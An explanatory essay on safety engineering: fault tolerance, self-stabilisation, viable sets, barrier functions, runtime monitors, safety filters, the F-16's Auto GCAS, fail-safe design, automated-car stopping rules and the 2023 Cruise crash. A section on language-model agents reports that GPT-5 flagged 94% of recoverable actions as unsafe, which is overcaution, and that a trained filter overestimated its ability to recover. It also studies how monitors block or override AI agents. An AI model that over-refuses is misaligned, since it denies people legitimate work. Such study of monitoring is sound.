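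Zero latency in program steps can still mean a delay in seconds, and a physical process may continue after the program halts. Roohitavaf and Kulkarni (2015), in *Stabilization and Fault-Tolerance in Presence of Unchangeable Environment Actions*, give the example of a pressure cooker on a heat source that is always on. If a fault blocks the vent, the pressure rises until a second valve opens. Treating the heat as a fault would be a mistake, since designers usually assume that faults stop for long enough to allow recovery, and the heat does not stop. In such a machine, detection and response together must take less time than the process needs to reach a violation.

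### Self-stabilisation

Some systems recover from every possible state. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, called a system self-stabilising if it always reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, from any starting state. The designs he knew for systems without central control lacked this property. They could, and usually did, stay in an illegitimate state forever once they entered one.

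*Benefit of Self-Stabilizing Protocols in Eventually Consistent Key-Value Stores* (2018) states the modern definition as two conditions on a set I of legitimate states:

- Closure: if s ∈ I and the program can step from s to s′, then s′ ∈ I.
- Convergence: every execution s₀, s₁, s₂, … contains some state sₗ ∈ I.

Self-stabilisation combines closure, a safety property, with convergence, a liveness property. In Gärtner's terms, the fault span of a self-stabilising program is the set of all its states, so the program can recover from any corruption of its variables.

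Dijkstra's first solution is a ring of machines, each of which stores a number and can read the number of its left neighbour. A machine that may move has a *privilege*, and the legitimate states are those with exactly one privilege in the ring. With four machines and the numbers 0 to 3, the rules are:

- Machine 0 has a privilege if its number equals its left neighbour's, machine 3's. When it moves, it adds 1 to its number, going from 3 back to 0.
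- Each other machine has a privilege if its number differs from its left neighbour's. When it moves, it copies that number.

Suppose a fault leaves the machines with the numbers 0, 2, 1 and 3. One possible recovery is:

| Numbers in machines 0 to 3 | Machines with a privilege | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | Machine 1 copies 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 3 | 2 and 3 | Machine 2 copies 0 |
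| 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 | Machine 3 copies 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Machine 0 changes to 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Machine 1 copies 1 |

From the third row on, there is always exactly one privilege, and it travels around the ring.

The ring recovers in whatever order the machines move. Only machine 0 creates new numbers, and the other three machines can hold at most three different numbers, so at least one of the four possible numbers is missing from them. Machine 0 works through all the numbers in turn, so at some point it holds one that no other machine has. It cannot move again until machine 3 holds the same number, which happens only after machines 1 and 2 have copied it too. All four machines then hold the same number, which is a legitimate state.

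Suppose that a privilege allows a train to enter a single-track tunnel. In the first row, three trains may enter at once. The ring will soon return to one privilege at a time, but the trains may collide first. The machines cannot wait for the ring to recover before letting trains in, because each can read only its own number and its neighbour's, and so cannot detect whether another machine also has a privilege. Self-stabilisation guarantees that a system will recover from any state, but it does not guarantee safety in the meantime.

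Roohitavaf and Kulkarni define a stronger property, *safe stabilisation*, which also forbids a given set of bad steps during recovery. Ordinary stabilisation is the special case in which this set is empty. Safe stabilisation is impossible if the environment can take one of the bad steps by itself, because the system might start in a state where that step comes next.

### Where recovery is the right goal

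It is often enough for a system to recover from failures of availability, data consistency or speed, because a short failure usually does little damage and the restored service is as good as before.

Data centres use this principle. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, has controllers that repeatedly compare the actual state of the machines with a desired state and reduce the difference. If the operator wants ten copies of a program and two crash, a controller starts two more. *Anvil* (2024), which presents a tool for proving such controllers correct, calls this process "fundamentally not a safety property" and specifies it as a liveness property. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), a faster design for the same job, likewise guarantees that the desired number of copies will eventually be running, provided that the controllers repeatedly regain contact with one another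 for long enough to pass messages from end to end.

In practice, controllers do not always converge as intended. The work on *Garen*, a system for making them more reliable, includes an analysis of their consistency bugs. Many remain unresolved, and developers often reject fixes because they would slow the system down or break compatibility with older software.

For data, the corresponding guarantee is *eventual consistency*, which means that if nobody makes further updates, all copies of an item will eventually agree. Bailis and Ghodsi point out in *Eventual Consistency Today* that this is purely a liveness property, so it allows any behavior before the copies agree. A database that always returned 42 would satisfy it, even if nobody had ever stored that number.

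Companies accept such a weak guarantee because a stronger one would make their systems slower and less available. When a network fault separates two servers, a social network can either refuse new posts until the servers reconnect, or accept them and let some followers see them late. Even without a fault, a server responds faster if it doesn't have to wait for the others. Bailis and Ghodsi applied a model to data stores at LinkedIn and predicted that reads would be consistent 99.9% of the time within 13.6 milliseconds of a write. For the slowest requests, this configuration was 16.5% faster than a strongly consistent one.

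Cash machines involve higher stakes. If a machine loses contact with the bank and keeps paying out, two people can withdraw the same money from a shared account. Banks accept this, and charge overdraft fees afterwards. Bailis and Ghodsi suggest that designers choose the option that maximises

B − C × R

where B is the benefit of weaker consistency, C the cost of each anomaly and R the rate of anomalies. For example, if staying open during network faults earns a bank $1,000 a day and causes 20 overdrafts that cost $15 each, the bank gains $700 a day.

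The same error in a hospital's drug records could lead two nurses to give a patient the same dose, because each sees a record showing that it has not yet been given. Updating the record does not remove the second dose from the patient's body. C may then be so large that no realistic saving in time justifies the risk, and the safety requirements should include "no nurse gives a dose on the basis of an outdated record". Whether designers can rely on recovery to restore consistency therefore depends on what people or machines do with the data before the copies agree.

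Whether a delay is acceptable also depends on what the system does. Gärtner notes that even a masking system may stall while faults continue, since it guarantees progress only eventually. A stall is acceptable for a web page, but a command to a car's brakes has a deadline, and missing it is a safety violation.

### Guarantees hold only for the faults on the list

Fault tolerance is always relative to a class of faults. Gärtner's program recovers from x = 0, but if some other fault sets x to 3, none of its actions applies and x stays at 3 forever. Adding the action "if x = 3, set x to 1" extends the fault span to include this state, but the designer has to anticipate the fault to add it.

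Recovery also requires the faults to stop for long enough. If a fault sets x back to 0 each time the program restores it to 1, x never reaches 2 again. Arora and Kulkarni therefore assume that only finitely many faults occur in an execution. Self-stabilisation depends on the same assumption, even though it guarantees recovery from every state. A self-stabilising system recovers from any finite number of transient faults, such as lost messages, corrupted memory and reboots (*The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms*, 2025).

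*Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026) describes strict stabilisation, a variant of self-stabilisation that tolerates machines that behave arbitrarily forever. But it guarantees eventual correctness only at machines far enough from the faulty ones.

Masking also needs redundancy, meaning states or actions that the system does not use when nothing goes wrong. Gärtner argues for this with a program that cycles through x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and has no spare states. If a fault changes x from 1 to 3, the program skips 2, and if it changes x from 1 to 0, the program repeats a step. Both new values also occur in normal operation, so a detector cannot find the fault from the current state.

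The standard form of redundancy keeps three copies of an input and assumes that at most one is corrupted. Arora and Kulkarni build this design in two stages. First, they add a detector that lets the program output the first copy only if it matches one of the other two. This makes the program fail-safe, because it outputs nothing if the first copy is corrupt. Then they add a corrector that lets the program output the second or third copy if it matches another copy. This makes the program masking, meaning that it still outputs the correct value despite the fault. However, if a fault corrupts two copies in the same way, the two wrong values match and the program may output one of them.

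If faulty processes can behave arbitrarily and send different messages to different neighbours, a system needs at least 3f + 1 processes in total to mask f faulty ones while the others reach agreement. Three copies therefore cannot mask even one such fault. Redundancy alone is also not enough, because the detectors and correctors can fail too, so they must tolerate the faults that they handle.

A system that masks faults can stay within its limits if each faulty component recovers quickly. *Early-Stabilizing Counting* (2026) analyses networks of n nodes that must keep a common count and can mask faults in just under a third of the nodes at once. Suppose, as in its example, that each node suffers a transient fault with probability 9/n in each round. A network of 300 nodes then has nine new faults per round on average and can mask 99 at once. If each node took 99 rounds to recover, about 285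 would be out of step at once and the count would fail. If each node recovers within five rounds, only about 45 are out of step at any time, and the network almost never loses count.

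## Preventing a violation while it can still be prevented

A violation of a safety property usually becomes unavoidable some time before it happens, so a designer needs to know the last moment at which the system can still prevent it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fallen tree that blocks the whole road. Its brakes start to work 0.5 seconds after the controller commands them, and then slow the car at 6 m/s². To stop, the car needs

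20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 10 + 33 = 43 metres

If the tree is 40 metres away when the controller first commands the brakes, the car will hit it about 2.8 seconds later, at about 6 m/s. During those 2.8 seconds, nothing the controller does can prevent the collision, even though the car has touched nothing and its log contains no violation of "the car never hits anything".

Formally, this partial execution is not yet irremediable, since the definition allows any continuation, even one in which the car stops dead within a metre. At 40 metres, the car has lost only the safe continuations that its brakes could produce. The designer therefore has to consider what the car can do as well as what the rule forbids. Heading towards the tree is hazardous at any distance, but from 60 metres the car can still stop with about 17 metres to spare.

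### The viable set

The *viable set* contains the states from which some available course of action still avoids every violation. At 20 m/s, the car is inside this set at 45 metres from the tree and outside it at 40. For a system with finitely many states, a short procedure computes the set:

1. Start with all the states that are not failures.
2. Remove every state that has no action whose every possible outcome stays in the set.
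3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

In symbols, S₀ is the set of non-failure states, and

Sₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Sₖ : some action leads from s only to states in Sₖ}

The procedure ends when Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ.

As a simplified example, a car drives along a road divided into cells at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step, the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. A state consists of the speed and the number of free cells ahead. The car crashes if its new speed is greater than the number of free cells.

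| Speed | Round 1 removes | Round 2 removes | Free cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| 2 | 0 free cells | Nothing | 1 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 free cells | 2 free cells | 3 |

At speed 3 with two free cells, the car can brake to speed 2 and move two cells without crashing. But it is then at speed 2 with no free cells, a state that round 1 removed, so round 2 removes the earlier state too. Round 3 removes nothing.

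Every remaining state has an action that keeps the car in the set, so the controller can keep choosing such actions forever. From a state removed in round k, no choice of actions is guaranteed to avoid a crash for k more steps. The procedure therefore keeps exactly the viable states.

When the controller cannot be sure what an action will do, safety must hold for every possible outcome. Suppose the road may be icy, and a moving car can slide one cell further than intended in any step. Speed 2 then requires two free cells instead of one, and speed 3 requires five instead of three. As the designer allows for more outcomes, the viable set shrinks and the car must drive more slowly.

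Other fields have their own names for these ideas. In viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, the *viability kernel* is the largest set of states from which a system can stay within given limits forever. When the limit is avoiding collisions, roboticists call a state outside this set an *inevitable collision state*, because every course of action from it ends in a collision.

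For continuous quantities such as metres and seconds, control theorists often compute a *safety value function* instead. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define it as

V(s) = max over policies of (min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ))

Here ℓ measures how far a state is from failure and is negative once the system has failed. V(s) is the smallest margin reached during the execution when the controller keeps that minimum as large as possible. If we count distance beyond the tree as negative, V is about 17 metres for the car at 60 metres and about −3 metres for the car at 40. The viable set consists of the states where V is at least zero.

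Computing V exactly is practical only for small systems. The standard method uses a grid of states, and the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 grid points for each quantity, a state made up of position and speed needs 10,000 points, and a state with six quantities needs a trillion.

### Barrier functions

Engineers can avoid computing the whole viable set if they find a function b(x) of the state x such that b is non-negative only in viable states. They then limit how quickly b may fall. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, give the *control barrier condition* for a system that moves according to ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, where u is the command:

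L_f b(x) + L_G b(x) u ≥ −κ(b(x))

The left side is the rate at which b changes under the command u. On the right, κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The condition lets b fall quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is near zero, and not at all when it is zero.

For a car with no braking delay, a suitable b is the free distance d minus the braking distance:

b = d − v² ÷ 12

If the car's acceleration is a, then b changes at the rate −v − va/6. With κ(b) = b, the condition becomes

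a ≤ 6 × (b ÷ v − 1)

The car, travelling at 20 m/s, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when it is 60 metres from the tree. At the same speed, it must brake at no less than 1 m/s² when it is 50 metres away, and it must brake fully at 33.3 metres, where b is zero.

If b starts at zero or above and the controller always issues a command that satisfies the condition, b never becomes negative, which control theorists call *forward invariance*. This guarantee also requires that the equations describe the real system, that a suitable command is always available and that commands take effect on time. Gao and colleagues warn that a guarantee for continuous time does not necessarily hold for a controller that acts at intervals or after a delay. For example, at 35 metres the barrier above is still positive, but with the half-second delay the car would need 43 metres to stop.

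Distance alone would not work as a barrier. A car ten metres from the tree satisfies "distance is positive" even if it is moving too fast to stop in time.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

These methods need a model that predicts what the system will do next, which many monitors lack. A firewall, for instance, checks only what a program has done so far and the step it is about to take. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that observes only the past and can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties.

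The proof derives three conditions from what such a monitor can do:

- It watches a single execution, so its policy must be one that each execution meets or breaks by itself. This excludes secrecy.
- It cannot count on what the program might do later, because the program may stop at any moment. If the policy forbids a partial execution, it must also forbid every continuation of it.
- It must reject a bad execution after finitely many steps.

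A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, a monitor can enforce the rule "once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except deliver the service", because it can halt the seller's program before it takes any other step. The monitor cannot enforce "every customer who pays receives the service", because the seller's program can stop after taking the money, and halting it would not deliver the service.

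Two monitors of this kind running together enforce both of their policies. But a monitor that halts more executions than necessary still enforces its policy, even if it halts every program immediately.

The monitor must also cover every route to a forbidden action. A program may have several ways to send a message, some hidden deep in the system, and a monitor that misses one does not enforce a ban on sending. The program must not be able to alter the monitor either.

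### Events that no monitor can block

A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property, and Schneider's theorem does not imply that it can. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit is ten program steps instead of ten seconds, halting works because the program takes no more steps.

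Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this exception into a general theory. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can block, and *only observable* ones, such as a tick of the clock. Two of their policies show the difference:

- After a failure, nobody logs in for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed.
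- Every request leads to a delivery within three time units. A monitor cannot enforce this. After three ticks without a delivery, the execution still complies with the policy. The fourth tick violates it, and the monitor cannot block a tick.

Basin and colleagues require an enforcement mechanism to leave compliant executions alone, so the monitor is not allowed to prevent late deliveries by refusing every request. That would also stop executions in which the delivery would have arrived on time. Under their generalised definition of safety, every violation must show in a partial execution that ends with a controllable action.

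Once the car is 40 metres from the tree, no one can block the events that lead to the collision, just as no one can stop the clock from ticking. The controller therefore has to act on an earlier event that it can still control. If the obstacle were a deer that might walk away, braking early would sometimes interrupt trips that would have ended safely.

### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can edit the program's actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses *edit automata*, monitors that can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf.

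Suppose a bank's rule is that every debit in its database has a matching credit. An execution breaks the rule after a debit and satisfies it again after the matching credit, so the rule is not a safety property. A halting monitor would have to stop the program at the debit. An edit automaton can hold the debit back while letting the program continue as if the debit had gone through. When the program issues the credit, the automaton writes both to the database. If the credit never comes, the automaton never writes the debit.

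Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any reasonable *renewal property*. A property is reasonable if a program can check whether a finite execution satisfies it and if an execution with no actions satisfies it. An infinite execution satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the automaton has repeated chances to release the actions it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

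"Every file that the program opens is eventually closed" is not a renewal property. A program could open files 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4 and so on. It eventually closes every file, but after the first step at least one file is always open, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can release the actions.

An edit automaton delays actions until they are acceptable rather than undoing violations, so it works only for actions that can wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, let the program read the reply and then decide the message should not have gone out, because the reply comes only if somebody receives the message. Actions whose effect depends on when they happen raise the same problem.

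### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* replaces a dangerous action with a backup action instead of halting the system. It repeats a short cycle:

1. A main controller, which may be a planner, a neural network or a person, proposes an action.
2. The filter tests whether the system could still stay safe after that action.
3. If it could, the filter passes the action. If not, it substitutes the backup action.

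Suppose the car's filter runs every half second and its backup action is full braking. At 60 metres from the tree, the planner proposes to hold the speed at 20 m/s. The car would then be 50 metres away and could still stop in 43 metres, so the filter allows the proposal. At 50 metres, the planner proposes to hold the speed again. This would put the car 40 metres from the tree, too close to stop, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops with about 7 metres to spare. The second proposal would have made a collision unavoidable, even though the car would not have hit the tree within the next half second.

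Filters test proposed actions in different ways. A barrier filter picks whichever command satisfying the barrier condition is closest to the proposed one. A predictive filter, as Gao and colleagues describe it, searches for a complete backup plan that starts with the proposed action and ends where the system can remain safely. If it finds none, it chooses the action closest to the proposed one that does have such a plan. As long as the model is exact, the rest of the previous backup plan is always available, so a predictive filter needs only one backup plan at a time and doesn't need a description of the whole viable set.

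### Where safety filters fail

A filter with a wrong model may intervene too late. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop. If the filter's model assumes a dry road, it still brakes only 50 metres from the tree, and the car hits the tree at about 9 m/s. Designers can allow for this by assuming weaker brakes, although the filter will then intervene earlier than necessary on dry roads. They also need a fallback for when the filter's calculation fails, since Gao and colleagues note that a barrier filter may find no permissible command near the boundary.

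Filters also depend on observations. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) considers a car that approaches a cat and then loses track of it. While the car can see the cat, it can wait until the cat has moved to one side and pass on the other. Once it loses sight of the cat, it must avoid every place the cat could have reached. If the cat can run at 5 m/s, after two seconds it could be anywhere within ten metres of where it was last seen.

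Laine and colleagues compute the states from which the car can stay safe even if it never sees the cat again. They work out where the cat could be at each later time, then find the states from which the car can avoid all those places. A car that stays within this smaller set always has a safe manoeuvre available if it loses sight of the cat. The guarantee assumes that the car detects this loss. If the perception software confidently reports the cat in the wrong place, the safe manoeuvre never starts.

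Detection can also come too late. Gao and colleagues define *lead time* as the interval between an alarm and the failure. This interval must be long enough for both the switch to the backup controller and the corrective action. If the car's monitor checked only for a collision in the next half second, it would raise the alarm ten metres from the tree, 33 metres too late. Old data also reduces the lead time. At 20 m/s, a camera image that is 0.2 seconds old shows the tree four metres further away than it is.

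Designers can reduce all these risks by making the filter intervene earlier, but a filter that intervenes too often makes the system useless. Needless interventions are also hard to count, because when the filter brakes a car and no collision follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented the collision.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Fighter aircraft provide some of the best operational evidence for safety filters. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

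The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then takes over at the last instant and pulls the aircraft up. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*.

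The system deliberately intervenes late, because fighter pilots often have to fly low and dive steeply. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, lists as one design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. The first was making a steep strafing attack, and the system pulled the aircraft up a split second before it would have hit the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a later case in which a trainee pilot from an allied country lost consciousness and the system flew the recovery.

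The manufacturer gives the highest published count: Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and reports that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind. If such crashes cause 75% of pilot deaths, the system could prevent about 73% of all F-16 pilot deaths.

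Both organisations helped to develop the system, and their counts include only successes. A full assessment would also need to count how often the system activated needlessly and how many crashes it failed to prevent. Still, the success with the unconscious pilot is hard to attribute to anything but the system, since nobody else was flying the aircraft.

A filter is also unusually well suited to avoiding the ground, because the ground does not move, engineers know precisely how an F-16 flies, and pulling up is nearly always a good backup action. Avoiding other aircraft, which can manoeuvre, requires a separate system.

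Use of Auto GCAS is still spreading. The US Air Force has had it on the F-35 since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (December 2026) reported that Lockheed Martin will supply it to Israel's defence ministry for F-16s.

### Filters for language-model agents

Most safeguards for language models block a proposed output if they classify it as unsafe. Pandya and colleagues argue that blocking is not enough for *agents*, models that act in the world, because refusing to act can itself cause harm. An agent that refuses to steer a fast car away from an obstacle causes a collision. Refusing is safe only if the system stays in the viable set when the agent does nothing.

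Their alternative, ReGuard, is a small language model (one billion parameters) trained as a safety filter. It reads a text description of the situation, estimates whether the system can still stay safe after a proposed action, and suggests a different action if not. Because it doesn't need access to an agent's internal workings, the same filter can protect different agents.

ReGuard learned by trial and error in simulators. For each action a in state s, leading to a new state s′, the training aims at the score

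Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}

where γ = 0.99. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a large reward later can make up for a crash. Here the score depends on the smallest margin along the way, so good results after a crash cannot make up for it. (This holds exactly only for γ = 1, but the slightly smaller value lets standard training methods work.) In the driving tests, the score also depends on reaching a goal.

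In the main test, a car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two obstacles, and the model can only steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each model drive the whole way:

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with direct access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
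| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025 and were not trained for this task, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would drive. The third row is the more useful comparison because it shows how the same small model performs when it does not learn from the consequences of its actions.

ReGuard wrongly flagged only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, whereas GPT-5 flagged 94%. But ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions from which its recovery attempts failed. It overestimated its ability to recover, which is a dangerous error in a safety filter.

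Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other language models as they drove simulated cars. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. This classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The cars it protected reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones.

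Adding a recovery policy to this classifier barely helped, even though one of the policies tested reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. The classifier detected danger only one step ahead, when it was often too late to recover. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together, so it tended to intervene while its backup action could still work. ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with all three models.

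In another test, the filter could only advise a simulated human driver. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% and cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%, although it intervened in 62.1% of time steps. With a driver who heeded only urgent warnings, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues supplied ReGuard with the correct manoeuvre in this test, so the results mainly measure how persuasive its advice was.

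The shopping test shows that doing nothing can also be unsafe for a software agent. The agent had to bring the total in a shopping cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. Refusing to remove anything would have left the cart over budget. One unprotected model removed cheap items first and ran out of removals with expensive ones still in the cart. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training, and eight carts are too few to show reliably which method is better.

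ReGuard has no formal guarantee, unlike a filter that uses an exactly computed viable set. It also needs a simulator that produces realistic consequences, which many tasks for software agents lack, and it is trained on only one fixed definition of failure at a time.

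## When stopping is safe and when it is not

Refusing to act is safe for an agent only if nothing bad happens while it does nothing. Engineers of physical machines have long designed around this condition, a practice called *fail-safe design*. A design is fail-safe if a failure puts the machine in a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm. Fail-safe tolerance, by contrast, means that a program never breaks its safety specification during faults. If an automated car's software halts on a level crossing, it may have followed every rule in its specification, but a train can still hit the car.

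Fail-safe design depends on a premise that designers often leave unstated:

- A safe state exists.
- The machine can reach it in time, despite the failure.
- The state stays safe for as long as the machine has to remain there.

### Trains, reactors and aircraft

A train on open track nearly meets the whole premise. In the standard air brake, pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or the train breaks in two, the pressure drops, and valves on each carriage apply the brakes with air stored on that carriage. No sensor, computer or driver has to do anything. The railway also makes stopping safe, because its signals keep other trains out of the stretch of track that a stopped train occupies.

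Even a stationary train is not always safe. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, it is usually safer to drive out than to stop, so many trains let the driver override the passengers' emergency brake. A parked train can also start moving again. In July 2013, an engineer left an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters who put out a fire on the locomotive shut down its engine, which stopped the compressor that supplied air to the brakes. The air leaked away, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It ran down into the town and killed 47 people.

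A nuclear reactor that has shut down is safe only while something cools it. The reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the material in its core continues to decay and give off heat. This heat is about 1% of the reactor's full power an hour after shutdown and about 0.4% after a day. For a reactor that had been producing 2,400 megawatts of heat, 0.4% is about 10 megawatts, enough to boil away some 15 tonnes of water an hour.

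On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered an automatic shutdown that successfully stopped all three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electricity grid, so diesel generators powered the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, and over the next few days all three reactor cores melted.

Reactor 1 had a backup cooling system that needed no pumps. As a fail-safe, its designers made the valves close if the leak-detection circuit lost power, so that radioactive steam could not escape through a burst pipe. Investigators concluded that the flood cut power to this circuit and the valves closed, which shut off the cooling when the reactor most needed it. Closing the valves was safe for a burst pipe but dangerous when the whole plant had lost power.

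An aircraft in flight has no safe state it can enter at once, since the nearest runway may be hours away. It must therefore be *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance. During take-off, stopping is no longer an option after a matter of seconds. Before departure, an airliner's crew calculates a decision speed, the limit up to which the aircraft can still stop on the runway. Beyond that speed the crew must take off even if an engine has failed, so a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb on one engine.

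Fail-operational design needs more redundancy than fail-safe design. Two computers that check each other are enough for a machine that can stop when they disagree, but a machine that must continue needs at least a third to outvote a faulty one.

The extra computers help only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three computers has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is about

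3p² = 3 in 100 million

But if one failure in a hundred has a common cause that disables all three computers, such as a software fault or a loss of power, that adds a probability of p ÷ 100, or 1 in a million. This is over thirty times the probability from independent failures. At Fukushima, a single wave flooded most of the plant's many generators.

### The minimal risk condition of an automated car

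A car can usually stop within seconds, but whether it is then safe depends on where it stops and what is around it. An automated car that cannot finish a trip should reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, which Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car may need to reach this state because it has broken down mechanically, its driving system has failed, a human driver has not responded to a request to take over, or the car has left its *operational design domain*, the conditions its makers designed it for.

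Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" need not have minimal risk in any objective sense, and that J3016, the industry standard that defines the term, excludes safety from its scope.

The definition also does not say how good a stopping place has to be. Stanford CIS (2022), a publication of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, distinguishes the *attainable* condition, which the automated system can reach, from the *expected* condition, which it should reach given the state of the rest of the vehicle and the road. If a car's software can only brake in the middle lane of a motorway, but the car itself could easily drive to the shoulder, the attainable condition is a stop in the middle lane and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. J3016 uses the attainable condition, so a less capable driving system has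 a lower standard to meet. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that the standard needs a minimum level.

International rules are about to make such a condition compulsory. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, calls the state a *mitigated risk condition*. If an automated feature relies on a person to take over when asked and nobody responds, the vehicle must reach this condition by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt.

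Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries party to the agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. A UN official told AFP, in a story carried by CTV News, that he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

The regulation leaves the choice of stopping place largely to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, explains that the requirements set out when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not how or where. The vehicle should be stationary with its parking brake on, and it could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot. Manufacturers must still present a *safety case*, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe.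 The safety case could cover the choice of stopping place.

One of the reporting duties may also not cover unsafe stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 comment by the standards body SAE on the duty to report a *failure* to reach the condition. SAE reads this duty as not covering a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or one that comes into conflict with other road users on the way.

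Under China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, a car that relies on a human to take over should aim to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic, and stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then dragged her while trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

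Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report came with a separate technical analysis. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. This is a reason to be cautious about its account of Cruise's dealings with regulators, but less so about its account of the physical events, which reflects badly on Cruise. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into one timeline. The excerpt below starts after a human driver in the next lane had hit the pedestrian, who was crossing against the signal, and thrown her towards the Cruise car.

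| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane. Braking now would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software misclassifies the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
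| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | Her legs have made a wheel slip, which triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
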